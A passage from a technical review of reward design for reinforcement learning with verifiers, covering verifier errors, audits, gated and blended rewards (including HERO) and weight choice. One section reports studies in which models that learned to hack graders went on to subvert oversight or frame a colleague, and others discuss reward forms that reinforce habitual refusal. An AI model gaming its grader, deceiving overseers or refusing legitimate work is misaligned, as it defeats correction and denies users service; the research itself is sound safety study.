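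Helff and colleagues call these passes false positives, which is right given what they wanted. The program tested the labels accurately, but nothing in the test required a rule that would work for other trains. The researchers therefore added a requirement that the same submission also pass after the trains are renamed. The rule about red cars still passes, while the list fails because it refers to the trains by their old names.

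Over 1,000 tasks, GPT-5 produced 4 lists that passed only the first test, and GPT-5 nano produced 368. GPT-5 mini produced 83 at its highest reasoning effort and none at its lowest. GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and the Ministral models produced none. Helff and colleagues attribute the difference to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which is plausible, although they had to presume how OpenAI trained its models. A comparison of two open models is better evidence. OLMo 3 32B produced no such lists, while OLMo 3.1, which had the same training for longer, produced 13.

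They also trained a 7-billion-parameter model themselves, once with each check. With the original check, the reward and the score under renaming rose together until about step 250 and then diverged. By step 500 the gap was about 3.5 points out of a possible 10. When the reward used the renamed trains, the gap stayed near zero. This is only one run of each kind in a single domain, but the runs differed only in the check, so it is the likely cause.

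Automated proof checking has the same weakness. Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, can certify that the proof establishes the formal statement, but Gupta and Joshi point out that it cannot certify that the statement expresses the intended problem. Similarly, the refund agent could open every conversation by asking the customer to agree to any refund the shop might later propose. The log would then show consent before every refund call. Requiring the record to name the amount would close this gap, but someone would have to anticipate the problem first.

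### Why random errors do less harm

Suppose a verifier passes a fraction $\rho^+$ of bad rollouts and fails a fraction $\rho^-$ of good ones, at random. A bad rollout then earns $\rho^+$ on average and a good one $1-\rho^-$. The difference is

$$J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-$$

With 10% false positives and 20% false negatives, good rollouts earn 0.8 on average and bad ones 0.1, so *J* is 0.7. Subtracting the group mean removes what both have in common, and training still pushes towards good rollouts, with 0.7 of the force. At *J* = 0 the policy learns nothing, and below zero it learns the wrong behaviour. (GRPO's division by the standard deviation changes the size of the push again.)

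The experiments that Gupta and Joshi collected broadly agree, but they do not establish a single error rate that training can tolerate. The last two rows of the table come from Egashira and colleagues' arithmetic experiments, where the errors were not random.

| Error in the reward | Result |
|---|---|
| Rewards flipped on 40% of questions, Qwen2.5-7B | 72.0% on a mathematics test, against 75.9% without errors |
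| Rewards flipped on 30% of questions, Llama-3.1-8B | Collapse |
| Rewards flipped for up to 15% of whole groups | Within 2 points of a run without errors |
| Rewards flipped for 10% of individual rollouts | Loss of 3.0 to 4.7 points |
| Every answer containing "Certainly" passes | 64.3%, against 85.6% without errors |
| Every answer containing "python" passes | 0.6%, against 85.6% without errors |

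False positives also seem to lower scores more than false negatives do. In one experiment, a model scored 20.8 without errors. With *J* fixed at 0.3, it scored 14.6 when most of the errors were false positives and 16.0 when most were false negatives.

Random errors are fairly harmless because they don't reward any particular behaviour, so they average out over many rollouts. A systematic error rewards the same feature every time, so the error rate rises during training, as it does with a learned judge. *J* treats this rate as fixed.

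The two trigger words in the table had different effects because of what the model wrote along with them. With "Certainly", the model put the word at the front of its answer and then did mostly correct arithmetic. It stopped improving once nearly everything it wrote passed. With "python", it learned to write Python-like code followed by an invented output, and it lost the ability to add. Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with a "conditional advantage", the average true advantage of the answers that contain the trigger. Common triggers led to collapse when this value was negative and to a plateau when it was positive. Rare triggers with a negative value tended to die out. Lyu, Zhao and Qin's exposure measure doesn't include whether the pattern helps or hurts the real task.

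A verifier's error rate before training is therefore a poor guide to how well the trained model will do. In another of these experiments, the verifier accepted answers within a certain distance above or below the correct one. When the researchers allowed errors on only one side, the initial false-positive rate fell, but the trained models did worse, probably because the reward now pushed them towards overestimating or underestimating.

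### What audits can add

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, work out when a rising reward hides falling quality. They assume that the verifier never fails a correct answer. Let *p* be the share of rollouts that pass and *q* the share of those passes that are false, so that the share of correct rollouts is

$$p_G = p\,(1-q)$$

Suppose the refund agent passes the consent check in 60% of rollouts, and 10% of those passes are false. Then the agent really complies in 0.6 × 0.9 = 54% of rollouts. After more training, the pass rate is 90%, but half the passes are false, so real compliance falls to 45% while the developer sees the reward rise by half. Near the starting point, each extra percentage point in the pass rate adds about 0.9 points of compliance, and each extra point in the false share removes about 0.6. Compliance therefore falls if the false share grows more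 than 1.5 times as fast as the pass rate.

False passes, the wrong answers that a rule accepts, reinforce themselves to some extent, because they contribute to each update in proportion to their share of all passes. Updates that make correct answers more likely relative to rejected ones can also change the probability of false passes. This leakage can either speed up or slow the growth of false passes.

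Moya and colleagues prove that the training logs can't guarantee that a developer will spot this. Suppose two shops have identical training runs, but every consent record reflects a real yes in one shop, while a tenth of them don't in the other. The prompts, rollouts, rewards and gradients are the same, so an alarm that relies only on these goes off equally often in both. For the same reason, no correction based on the logs alone is guaranteed to reduce false passes without also losing correct answers. The log-reading agent of Wang, Hao and colleagues did locate the onset of hacking. This is consistent with the proof because an LLM brings its own standard for a good answer, which is information from outside the logs.

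Moya and colleagues' remedy is to buy some outside information through audits. An audit establishes whether an accepted rollout was really correct, for instance by having a person read the transcript. Simply making the audited false passes less likely may also make correct answers less likely, since the same parameters produce both. So they add this correction to each update:

$$u = -\lambda\left(\nabla p_H - \frac{g\cdot\nabla p_H}{\lVert g\rVert^2}\,g\right)$$

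Here *g* is the ordinary update direction, $\nabla p_H$ is the direction that makes the audited false passes more likely, and λ sets the strength of the correction. The second term in the brackets removes the part of the correction that would change the overall pass rate. Every pass is either correct or false, so if the audits cover the false passes, any probability the correction takes from them goes to correct answers.

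Researchers tested the correction on a 0.5-billion-parameter model that had to replace digits in a string according to given rules, with a verifier that checked only the last two digits. Each prompt included a hint in which those two digits were right and the earlier ones were wrong. With ordinary GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of answers on test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. With the correction, 97.2% were correct when the researchers audited every accepted answer, and 95.2% when they audited a quarter of them.

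Those numbers come from a toy task with a single planted exploit, and the audits were always right. The mathematical guarantee applies to only one small step at a time. In a run with 256 rollouts per step, auditing a quarter of the passes could mean reading about 60 transcripts a step, so the auditor would often have to be another model, with the weaknesses of any learned judge.

Egashira and colleagues tried something simpler, using a perfect verifier for some of the training steps. One step in ten was enough for runs that would have plateaued to keep improving, though with a delay. Preventing the "python" kind of collapse required using the perfect verifier for half the steps. In most cases the policy kept producing the trigger but also learned to do the arithmetic correctly.

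### Does gaming a grader spread to other behaviour?

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that the harm from reward hacking may extend beyond the task. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) describes the finding that models that learned to hack the company's production coding environments went on to misbehave in unrelated evaluations. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) lists the behaviours as reasoning about undesirable goals, cooperating with malicious actors and trying to subvert oversight. This spread from a narrow fault to general misconduct is usually called emergent misalignment. Anthropic also found that if the training prompt told the model that hacking was acceptable, the model still hacked but the misbehaviour did not spread. This remedy is known as inoculation prompting.

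Outsiders could not inspect Anthropic's models or environments, so Golechha and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, repeated the work with open models of 7 to 120 billion parameters. They described the hacks to the models, either in the prompt or in synthetic documents that the models were trained on beforehand. The models readily learned to hack, but this led to other misbehaviour only unevenly. In the runs that used only documents and in which models learned to hack, the average rate of misbehaviour was between 5.7% and 12.8%. Much of it came from one scenario, in which a trading assistant can frame a human colleague for a compliance violation. One 7-billion-parameter model framed the colleague 65% of the time in one run and 39% in another that differed only in its random seed. When the hacks were described in the prompt, the largest model barely changed.

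Jose and Stastny got a clearer result in September 2026, when they trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on 103 coding problems with deliberately wrong tests, five times for each condition. Misalignment rose as the model learned to hack, but not in runs where it never learned to. Inoculation prompting brought misalignment scores back to about the level of models that had not hacked, although Jose and Stastny note that Golechha and colleagues had measured no benefit from it. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two smaller models trained with a prompt of this kind hacked nearly every time during training and almost never after it was removed. The effect on hacking itself therefore has some support from outside Anthropic, but the two replications of the effect on wider misbehaviour conflict.

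A developer might prefer to teach the model, before training, that hacking a test is a legitimate way to find the test's flaws. Jose and Stastny tried this with about 56,000 synthetic documents. The model came to endorse the idea, even under hostile questioning. But after it learned to hack, it was more misaligned than models that had never seen the documents, with misalignment scores of 0.37 to 0.55 compared with 0.25 to 0.36.

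These experiments used crude hacks, such as exiting the program before any test runs, and the researchers had told the models about them. The wrong programs in Zhang's experiment look like honest attempts, and Zhang did not test whether rewarding them leads to bad behavior elsewhere. If bad behavior spreads because the model knows it is cheating, a consent check that sometimes misreads the log is less worrying than one the agent can pass by writing the consent record itself.

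## How can the two scores be combined into one reward?

GRPO needs one reward per rollout, but each of the refund agent's rollouts has two scores, the quality score *q* and the violation flag *v*. We assume for now that both are accurate, so any problem with the reward comes from the formula that combines them. The table applies five formulas to the four rollouts from the refund example: A (good service), B (mediocre service), C (an excellent reply that skipped consent) and D (an immediate refusal).

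| Form | Reward | A | B | C | D | Mean | Advantage of C | Advantage of D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | $q - 0.3v$ | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.20 | 0.54 | +0.51 | −1.52 |
| Hard gate | $q(1-v)$ | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.38 | −1.24 | −0.58 |
| Soft gate | $q(1-0.6v)$ | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.20 | 0.47 | −0.41 | −1.24 |
| Conditioning | $(1-v)(1+q)$ | 1.80 | 1.50 | 0 | 1.20 | 1.13 | −1.65 | +0.11 |
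| Stratified ranges | 0 ± 0.05 or 1 ± 0.05 | 1.05 | 1.00 | −0.05 | 0.95 | 0.74 | −1.73 | +0.47 |

The shop wants training to discourage both C and D, so the last two columns should be negative. Only the two gates make both columns negative in this example.

The weighted sum, $r = q - \lambda v$, subtracts a fixed penalty for a violation. With λ = 0.3, C still gets a reward of 0.65, which is above the group's mean of 0.54, so training reinforces skipping consent. C drops below the mean only when λ exceeds 0.45, and this threshold would be different for a group with different quality scores.

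A hard gate multiplies the quality score by zero after a violation, so C gets 0 however good the reply was. As long as *q* is never negative, no violation can score above its group's mean. But many reward models produce negative scores. If a dull but compliant reply scores −2, a violation that scores 0 beats it, so the developer has to rescale the scores to be non-negative before applying the gate.

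A soft gate keeps part of a flagged rollout's score, in this case 40%. C gets 0.38, below the mean of 0.47. If the flag was wrong, for example because the customer had consented in writing, the rollout loses less than it would under a hard gate. But whether a soft gate discourages C depends on the rest of the group. If A were replaced with a second immediate refusal, the mean would fall to 0.32 and training would reinforce C again.

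Conditioning means paying one reward term only when another has reached a threshold. In the table, a compliant rollout earns 1 for complying and its quality score on top, while a violation earns neither. Hu, Jing and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Compliance*, used this form to train a model that decides whether European AI and data-protection law permits or prohibits something:

$$R = R_{\text{format}} \cdot (R_{\text{comply}} + \alpha)$$

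$R_{\text{format}}$ is 1 if the answer follows the required layout, $R_{\text{comply}}$ is 1 if the verdict is right, and α is the reward for the layout alone. An answer with the right verdict in the wrong layout gets no reward.

Such a credit gives a compliant reply with a quality score of 0 a higher reward than a violation, whereas a plain hard gate scores them the same. For the refund agent, though, it also raises the reward for D, the refusal. If the credit exceeds 0.7, D rises above the group's mean and training reinforces it. This doesn't happen in groups without violations, because every rollout gets the same credit and only quality separates them. But violations may be common early in training, and the policy could learn to refuse habitually.

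Stratified ranges put compliant and non-compliant rollouts in separate bands, and the judge's score determines only where a rollout falls within its band. In the table, the bands are narrow, so D earns nearly as much as A.

### When every rollout breaks the rule

Suppose all four rollouts in a group skip consent, with quality scores of 0.9, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. Under a hard gate they all earn 0, so every reward equals the group mean and the policy learns nothing from the group. Such groups can be common. If the agent obtains consent in only 5% of its rollouts, 81% of groups of four contain no compliant rollout, as do 44% of groups of 16.

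The weighted sum and the soft gate do produce a signal here, but it is unrelated to consent. The weighted sum subtracts 0.3 from all four rewards and therefore from their mean, so the advantages still depend only on the judge's scores. The soft gate multiplies every reward by 0.4, and GRPO cancels that factor when it divides by the standard deviation. Both methods therefore reinforce the rollout with the highest judge score even though it broke the rule, which is arguably worse for the shop than getting no signal from the group.

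One way out is partial credit for the rule. If consent is one of five required steps, the reward can pay for the share *c* of steps completed and add the quality score only once that share reaches a threshold τ:

$$r = c + q \cdot \mathbf{1}[c \ge \tau]$$

The last factor is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if not. A rollout with three completed steps then scores higher than one with two, even if neither receives the quality term. Another way is to fine-tune the model on compliant examples first, as Hu and colleagues did for their format gate, so that some rollouts pass from the start.

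### Separate ranges for right and wrong answers

In mathematics, a judge's scores for failed attempts are more useful, because the best of eight failures may be nearly right or a correct answer that the program failed to recognise. Tao, Kulikov and colleagues, most of them at Meta, built a reward called HERO around this idea in *Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025), which they presented at the ICLR conference in 2026.

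The researchers began by comparing scorers on 250 mathematics problems whose answers are awkward to check. Three models answered each problem, which gave 750 answers. The reward model, AceMath-7B-RM, produces a continuous score, so they tried several pass marks.

| Scorer | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Strict matching program | 10.1% | 0.3% |
| Math-Verify library | 38.6% | 1.6% |
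| The verl toolkit's version of math_verify | 68.4% | 0.0% |
| LLM trained to verify answers | 49.5% | 6.3% |
| Reward model, pass mark 1 | 91.7% | 46.4% |
| Reward model, pass mark 3 | 84.2% | 33.5% |
| Reward model, pass mark 5 | 73.8% | 23.9% |
| Reward model, pass mark 7 | 62.4% | 18.1% |

The reward model finds more of the correct answers than any program, but only at pass marks where it also accepts between a quarter and a half of the wrong ones. At a pass mark of 7 it is worse than the best program on both counts. This is a good argument against letting it decide what passes, and HERO doesn't. The program sorts the answers into accepted and rejected, and the reward model's score $s$ only ranks them within each group:

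$$\hat r = \begin{cases} -\alpha + 2\alpha \cdot \dfrac{s - s_{\min}}{s_{\max} - s_{\min} + \epsilon} & \text{if the program rejects the answer} \\[2ex] (1-\beta) + 2\beta \cdot \dfrac{s - s_{\min}}{s_{\max} - s_{\min} + \epsilon} & \text{if the program accepts it} \end{cases}$$

The minimum and maximum are calculated separately for the accepted and rejected answers to each prompt, and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. With α = β = 0.05, rejected answers get rewards between −0.05 and 0.05, and accepted ones between 0.95 and 1.05. The two ranges can't overlap as long as α + β is less than 1.

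As Tao and colleagues say, HERO gives more credit to correct answers that the program wrongly rejects, but only a little. When other answers to the same prompt pass, the wrongly rejected one earns at most 0.05 and training still discourages it. The benefit comes when the program rejects every answer to a prompt and the reward model supplies the whole signal. If GRPO then divides by the standard deviation, the size of α has no effect, so the narrow band no longer restrains the reward model.

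HERO also multiplies each reward by a weight that depends on how much the reward model's scores for a prompt vary:

$$w = w_{\min} + \frac{w_{\max} - w_{\min}}{1 + e^{-k(\sigma - \bar\sigma)}}$$

Here σ is the standard deviation of the scores for this prompt and $\bar\sigma$ is a running average. Prompts whose scores vary more get more weight. The main text gives a range for *w* of 0.5 to 2.0 with *k* = 5, and the appendix gives 0.4 to 3.0 with *k* = 6. A more serious puzzle is that *w* is the same for every rollout of a prompt. It multiplies the rewards, their mean and their standard deviation, so it cancels in the usual GRPO formula. The weighting can work only in a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

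### What HERO gained

The main experiments used Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter model, after a short round of fine-tuning. The researchers trained it on 2,000 easy-to-check problems, 2,000 hard-to-check problems, or 1,000 of each. They then tested it on four benchmarks that a program can mark and two that GPT-4o marked against known answers. Each cell below gives the average score on the program-marked benchmarks, followed by the average on the other two. Before reinforcement learning, the model scored 48.2 and 47.1.

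| Training problems | Reward model alone | Program alone | HERO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to check | 56.4 / 54.6 | 58.3 / 57.1 | 62.0 / 66.3 |
| Hard to check | 55.1 / 53.7 | 47.4 / 54.2 | 56.8 / 56.5 |
| Both | 55.1 / 54.0 | 56.1 / 58.9 | 58.8 / 64.1 |

HERO has the best average in every row. The same is true for a second, weaker model, OctoThinker-8B, where HERO beat the better of the two single rewards by 2.0 to 5.6 points.

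The hard-to-check row is less impressive than it looks. HERO beats the program by 9.4 points on the program-marked tests but by only 2.3 on the others, and it beats the reward model by only 1.7 and 2.8 points, respectively. This would be expected if the program puts many correct answers in the wrong band, though OctoThinker did not show this pattern. The label is also doubtful, because the researchers counted a problem as hard to check if a model's answer to it failed the program's test. Some of those answers were probably wrong, which makes the problem hard to solve rather than hard to check.

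A stronger alternative to HERO is an LLM that labels each answer correct or incorrect. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the judge, training on the easy problems gave scores of 58.1 and 62.5, recovering more than half of HERO's gain over the program on the GPT-4o-marked tests. Training on the mixed problems gave 58.0 and 63.3, both less than a point below HERO's scores.

Training with the reward model alone was also riskier than its row in the results table suggests. On hard-to-check problems, the average score the model gave rose from below 5 to over 30 within 100 steps. Over the same period, accuracy on the MATH500 benchmark fell from about 75% at step 50 to below 20%, and it was close to zero by step 150. The 79.6% reported for this setup presumably comes from a checkpoint before the collapse. A developer without a set of known answers would not have known when to stop training. When the training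 problems were easy to check, accuracy rose to about 80% and stayed there.

Several further experiments varied one part of HERO at a time, with the easy-to-check training problems. (The hard-to-check scores here are for HardVerify-Math alone, the set of 250 problems, on which the full method scored 73.2.)

- Grading the rejected answers mattered more than grading the accepted ones. With a graded band for rejected answers and a flat reward of 1 for accepted ones, the model scored 61.4 and 68.4, up from 59.4 and 62.2.
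- A range of 0.05 worked best on the easy-to-check tasks. On mixed tasks, where the program rejects more correct answers, 0.1 or 0.2 worked better, and still wider ranges slightly lowered the scores.
- Removing the variance weighting lowered the scores from 62.0 and 73.2 to 60.8 and 69.4. The second drop is about ten problems out of 250, which could be chance.
- Replacing the 7-billion-parameter reward model with one of 72 billion parameters gave 62.8 and 71.4, so a model ten times as large barely helped.

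That last result contrasts with the rubric experiments at Scale AI, where a stronger judge made a large difference, probably because those judges decided the whole reward. HERO's reward model can never score an answer the rule rejected above one it accepted. If that explains the difference, a developer with a good rule can save money on the judge. But this is a single comparison in mathematics, where the rule is unusually good.

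Tao and colleagues also checked how well the reward model separates accepted from rejected answers. On the median prompt, an accepted answer outscored a rejected one 92% of the time, though on about one prompt in seven the model did little better than guessing. This is mildly reassuring about the reward model but irrelevant to HERO, which uses the program to separate the two groups. HERO needs the reward model to rank the rejected answers sensibly, and nobody measured whether it does.

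### Why simple blending did worse

The appendix to *Hybrid Reinforcement* compares HERO with an ordinary weighted blend of the program's verdict and the reward model's score.

| Reward | Easy-to-check tests | HardVerify-Math |
|---|---|---|
| Program alone | 58.3 | 61.0 |
| Blend, 10% program | 57.6 | 60.2 |
| Blend, 50% program | 58.7 | 61.4 |
| Blend, 90% program | 55.9 | 60.4 |
| HERO without variance weighting | 60.8 | 69.4 |
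| HERO | 62.0 | 73.2 |

So blending gained practically nothing over the program alone. Tao and colleagues explain that the reward model's errors distort the blended reward because the program doesn't limit the model's scores. HERO without the variance weighting still beats every blend, which suggests that most of its advantage comes from the separate bands.

The scale of the scores may partly explain these results. In the 90% blend, the program contributes 0.9 to the reward for a correct answer. If the blend used the reward model's raw scores, a 10-point difference between two answers would change the reward by 1.0, so the reward model's score could outweigh the program's even with a weight of 10%. However, the results don't rise or fall steadily with the weight, and the 90% blend did worse on the easy tests than the program alone. Differences of two or three points in this table may therefore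 be noise between training runs, but HERO's 12-point lead on HardVerify-Math is less likely to be noise.

### Adding a judge to an agent's reward

A weighted sum can work well when its scales are under control. Fan, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Reasoning Reward Model for Agents*, trained an 8-billion-parameter agent that could search the web, read files and run code. Their judge, Agent-RRM, reads the whole rollout without seeing the correct answer. It reasons about the rollout, writes a short critique of its flaws and gives it a score from 0 to 1. They trained the judge on assessments written by GPT-OSS-120B and added its score to a rule that checks the final answer:

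$$R = R_{\text{rule}} + \lambda R_{\text{model}}, \qquad \lambda = 0.3$$

Here λ multiplies the judge's score, not the rule's. A correct answer earns at least 1 and a wrong answer at most 0.3, so the sum, like HERO's bands, guarantees that correct answers rank above wrong ones. But HERO stretches the judge's scores to fill the band even when they are nearly equal, while the sum keeps small differences small, at least until GRPO divides by the standard deviation.

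The researchers compared three versions of the training. The first used the rule alone and the second added the judge's score. In the third, the agent also made a second attempt after reading the judge's critique, and GRPO compared the first and second attempts in one group. The agent had no access to critiques at test time. Averaged over four benchmarks of each kind, the results were:

| Benchmarks | Rule alone | Rule and score | Rule, score and critique |
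|---|---|---|---|
| General agent tasks and search | 29.1 | 33.3 | 35.9 |
| Questions needing several facts | 58.1 | 62.0 | 63.8 |
| Mathematics | 69.7 | 72.4 | 74.7 |

Adding the score helped on 11 of the 12 benchmarks. The largest gain was 11.2 points on Bamboogle, a set of questions that require combining facts, and the one loss was 0.4 points on school mathematics. Some gains are tiny, such as the rise from 50.0% to 53.3% on AIME 2024, which is one more problem solved out of 30. Still, gains on nearly every benchmark are unlikely to be luck. Adding the critique then improved mathematics results by about as much as the score had, so a single number evidently leaves out much of the useful information the judge could provide.

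Fan and colleagues also varied λ on two benchmarks. Performance levelled off between 0.2 and 0.4 and declined slightly at 0.5. They did not train on the judge's score alone or try a gate, so the comparison supports adding a judge to a rule but doesn't show that a sum is the best way to combine the two.

*Agentic Reward Modeling* (2025), an earlier additive design, uses agents to check answers. A router decides which checks a request needs, separate verification agents test factual accuracy and instruction following, and a final component combines their findings with a conventional reward model's score. The system beat other reward models on benchmarks of reward quality, though it averaged only 72.5%. It also did better at picking the best of several answers and at supplying pairs for direct preference optimization, a method that trains a model on fixed pairs of better and worse answers.

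Neither use exposes the system to optimization by reinforcement learning. The router is another weak point for a requirement like consent, because even an accurate consent check doesn't help in conversations where the router skips it.

HERO and Agent-RRM both suit tasks in which the rule measures the main goal, a correct answer, and the judge adds detail. For the refund agent, the main goal is good service, which only the judge measures, and the rule limits how the agent may achieve it. If the shop used Agent-RRM's formula, with 1 for compliance plus 0.3*q*, the immediate refusal would earn 1.06 against a group mean of 0.93, and training would reinforce it. HERO's narrow bands have the same problem, but wider bands would fix it in this group. With α = β = 0.4, the refusal earns 0.6, just below the mean of 0.65, and no violation can outscore a compliant rollout.

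### Routing instead of combining

Most large developers avoid combining the two scores on most prompts by sending each type of prompt to one scorer. *Kimi K2* (2025), the report on a trillion-parameter open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, describes a joint reinforcement learning stage in real and simulated environments. According to the technical notes *Read on Kimi-K2* (2025), mathematics, coding and logic puzzles got pass-or-fail checks. For creative writing and other subjective requests, the model judged its own answers in pairs, using rubrics. DeepSeek-V3.2 divides its prompts in a similar way.

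The newest models also separate the training runs. *Kimi K3* (2026) describes a 2.8-trillion-parameter model, released in July, that was trained with reinforcement learning in general, agentic and coding domains at several levels of reasoning effort. Tim Rots's independent implementation of *Kimi K3* lists nine specialist models, one for each combination of domain and effort, and a final step that distils several teachers into one model. It also lists an "agentic generative reward model". The name suggests an LLM judge that can take steps of its own before it scores. DeepSeek-V4 also distils separately trained specialists. Developers who train this way don't have to decide how to weigh a mathematics score against a writing score, because each specialist learns from its own reward and the final model imitates the relevant specialist.

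Routing by prompt doesn't help the refund agent, however, because its two scores conflict within a single conversation. Training a specialist only on refunds wouldn't remove the conflict.

A finer version routes each criterion, instead of each prompt, to either a program or an LLM. Yu and colleagues used rubrics of this kind and trained the LLM both to extract values for the program and to judge the other criteria itself. They had several frontier models apply each rubric to sample answers and kept the median credit for each criterion. They then used reinforcement learning to reward the judge for producing valid structured output, extracting the right value where a program would do the comparison, and matching the median credit elsewhere. They did not score its written reasoning. Taking the median reduces the noise from any single model, but the judge still learns mistakes that most of the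 models share.

For the refund agent, criterion-level routing would have a program check consent and a judge assess courtesy. The shop would still have to combine the verdicts into one reward. If it takes a weighted average, as many rubric systems do, an excellent reply can make up for the missing consent, just as it could with the weighted sum.

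## How are the weights chosen?

A weight in a summed reward sets how much of one term offsets another. In $r = q - \lambda v$ with λ = 0.3, one consent violation cancels 0.3 points from the judge, so training favours skipping consent whenever that raises the judge's score by more than 0.3. A developer can work out such trade-offs before training. The refund agent's rollout C, the excellent reply without consent, has a quality score of 0.95, and ranking it below each of the other rollouts takes a different λ.

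| To rank C below | Check catches every violation | Check catches half |
|---|---|---|
| A (good service, 0.80) | λ above 0.15 | λ above 0.30 |
| B (mediocre service, 0.50) | λ above 0.45 | λ above 0.90 |
| D (immediate refusal, 0.20) | λ above 0.75 | λ above 1.50 |

The thresholds double in the last column because a check that misses half of all violations deducts only λ/2 on average. Training also still reinforces C whenever the check misses it. At λ = 0.9, C's advantage is −1.17 when the check catches it and +1.17 when it doesn't, so the two updates cancel out.

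False alarms set an upper limit on λ. Suppose the same check also flags 10% of the rollouts that serve the customer properly, but never flags an immediate refusal, because it involves no refund. B then earns 0.5 − 0.1λ on average, which is less than the 0.2 that D earns for refusing if λ exceeds 3. Only values between 1.5 and 3 keep the order the shop wants (A, B, D, C). If the false-alarm rate is 20%, no value of λ keeps that order, and the shop has to improve the check instead of adjusting the weight.

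The same thing happens inside rubrics. According to Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, a criterion's effective weight is its set weight times its "reward gain", the difference between the judge's average score when an answer meets the criterion and when it doesn't. When they used a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model as the judge, with yes-or-no verdicts, the gain averaged 0.71 out of a possible 1, with a standard deviation of 0.37, so criteria with equal set weights had quite different effective weights.

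Correcting each criterion's score by dividing it by its gain usually made the rankings worse, even though the researchers calculated the gains from true labels. When they applied this correction to the judge's raw scores, the share of answer groups in the right order fell from 75.3% to 70.3% on one dataset and from 14.9% to 12.4% on another. One reason is that dividing by a small gain magnifies the judge's errors. Doubling λ to make up for a check that misses half the violations has a similar drawback. The researchers got better rankings by limiting how much any one criterion can contribute to the difference between two answers. That suits a rubric of equally important criteria, but the shop wants consent to count for more than the rest.

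An exchange rate also determines how much risk the agent will accept. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) recommends finding the risk at which a reward makes two options equally good, then comparing it with the risk people would accept. Suppose the refund agent can't tell whether a customer's message counts as consent. Going ahead earns 0.95 if it does and, with an accurate check, 0.95 − λ if it doesn't. Asking again earns 0.80. The options are equally good when the probability of a violation is 0.15/λ, which is 50% at λ = 0.3 and 15% at λ = 1. To make the agent ask whenever the risk exceeds 1%, the shop would need λ = 15, five times the upper limit in the false-alarm example.

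Most of the driving rewards that Knox and colleagues examined failed this kind of test. They warn against adjusting a reward until the trained agent performs better, because nobody examines what else the adjustment changes. They also suggest expressing driving rewards in money. A shop could do that more easily than a car maker, since it can estimate what a disputed refund costs.

### Picking the numbers by hand

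Many developers simply choose weights that look sensible. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the Safety-Utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning*, did so when they trained reasoning models of 4 to 14 billion parameters to look up safety rules with a tool instead of memorizing them. The training prompts were either harmful or "sensitive", meaning that they sound dangerous but are fine to answer. (One test prompt of this kind asks how to beat one's wife at checkers.) The reward has five parts:

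$$R = P_h P_f (R_s + R_c - P_r)$$

- $R_s$ is the safety reward. A safe response earns 1.5 on a harmful prompt and 0.5 on a sensitive one, and an unsafe response earns 0.
- $R_c$ is the compliance reward, which applies only to sensitive prompts. Answering earns 1 and refusing earns 0.
- $P_r$ deducts 0.4 for each faulty call to the look-up tool.
- $P_h$ sets the whole reward to zero if the model pretends to have looked up a rule.
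- $P_f$ penalizes malformed output.

Qwen3Guard, a model that classifies content as safe or unsafe, determines the first two terms. A good answer to a sensitive prompt earns 1.5, the same as refusing a harmful prompt. Refusing a sensitive prompt earns 0.5.

These numbers also have an indifference point. If the model thinks a prompt is harmful with probability *h*, refusing earns 1.5*h* + 0.5(1 − *h*) on average and answering fully earns 1.5(1 − *h*). The two are equal at *h* = 0.4, so, leaving aside GRPO's normalization, this reward favours answering any request that the model thinks has less than a 40% chance of being harmful. That may be defensible for mild harms but hardly for biosafety, which the team's rule document also covers.

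The team say they chose this form to keep the reward simple. Their ablations don't vary the main values, so they offer no evidence that 1.5 is better than 1 or 3. In their tests of the 4-billion-parameter model, the reward raised the average safety score from 65.7% to 98.9% while over-refusal stayed at 6.0%. But Qwen3Guard also graded those tests, so any of its mistakes that the policy learned to exploit would count as successes.

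They also tested deducting 0.1 for each look-up on a sensitive prompt, because the model consulted the rules more and more often during training. Within 50 steps, the model had stopped looking up rules for those prompts. Although 0.1 is small next to a reward of 1.5, it is the only difference in reward between rollouts when every rollout of a prompt gives a good answer. The importance of a weight therefore depends on how much the other reward terms vary within a group of rollouts.

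The team's own remedy changes the advantages instead of the reward, giving more weight to whichever behaviour is rarer in the group. If six of eight rollouts consult the rules and two answer directly, it multiplies the advantages of the six by about 0.85 and those of the two by about 1.46. Compared with ordinary GRPO, this reduced look-ups by about 10% and raised the average on general reasoning tests from 76.5 to 79.1, but over-refusal also rose from 4.4% to 6.0%.

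Giving a term more weight doesn't always improve what it measures. In *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning* (2026), researchers trained language models to produce formal descriptions of workflows, using rewards that each gave extra weight to a different aspect of quality. With a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, every weighted reward improved the descriptions' pragmatic quality but worsened their syntax, even when syntax had the extra weight.

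### Fitting the weights to a ranking

OpenAI's Rule Based Rewards method (Mu et al., 2024) uses an optimizer instead of guesswork to choose the weights. People decide how replies should rank, and the optimizer finds weights that produce that ranking.

The method starts from a written policy that assigns each type of request a plain refusal, a sympathetic refusal (for messages about self-harm) or an answer. The researchers broke these responses down into propositions, yes-or-no statements about a reply such as "it contains a short apology" or "it judges the user". A grader LLM checks each proposition, and the probability it gives to "yes" becomes a feature φ. Multiplying the relevant probabilities and rescaling the products gives five more features, the probabilities that the reply belongs to classes such as "ideal" or "disallowed". The team tuned the grader's prompts on 518 replies they had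 labelled by hand.

The total reward adds a weighted sum of these features to the score of a reward model trained only on helpfulness:

$$R_{\text{tot}} = R_{\text{rm}} + \sum_i w_i \phi_i$$

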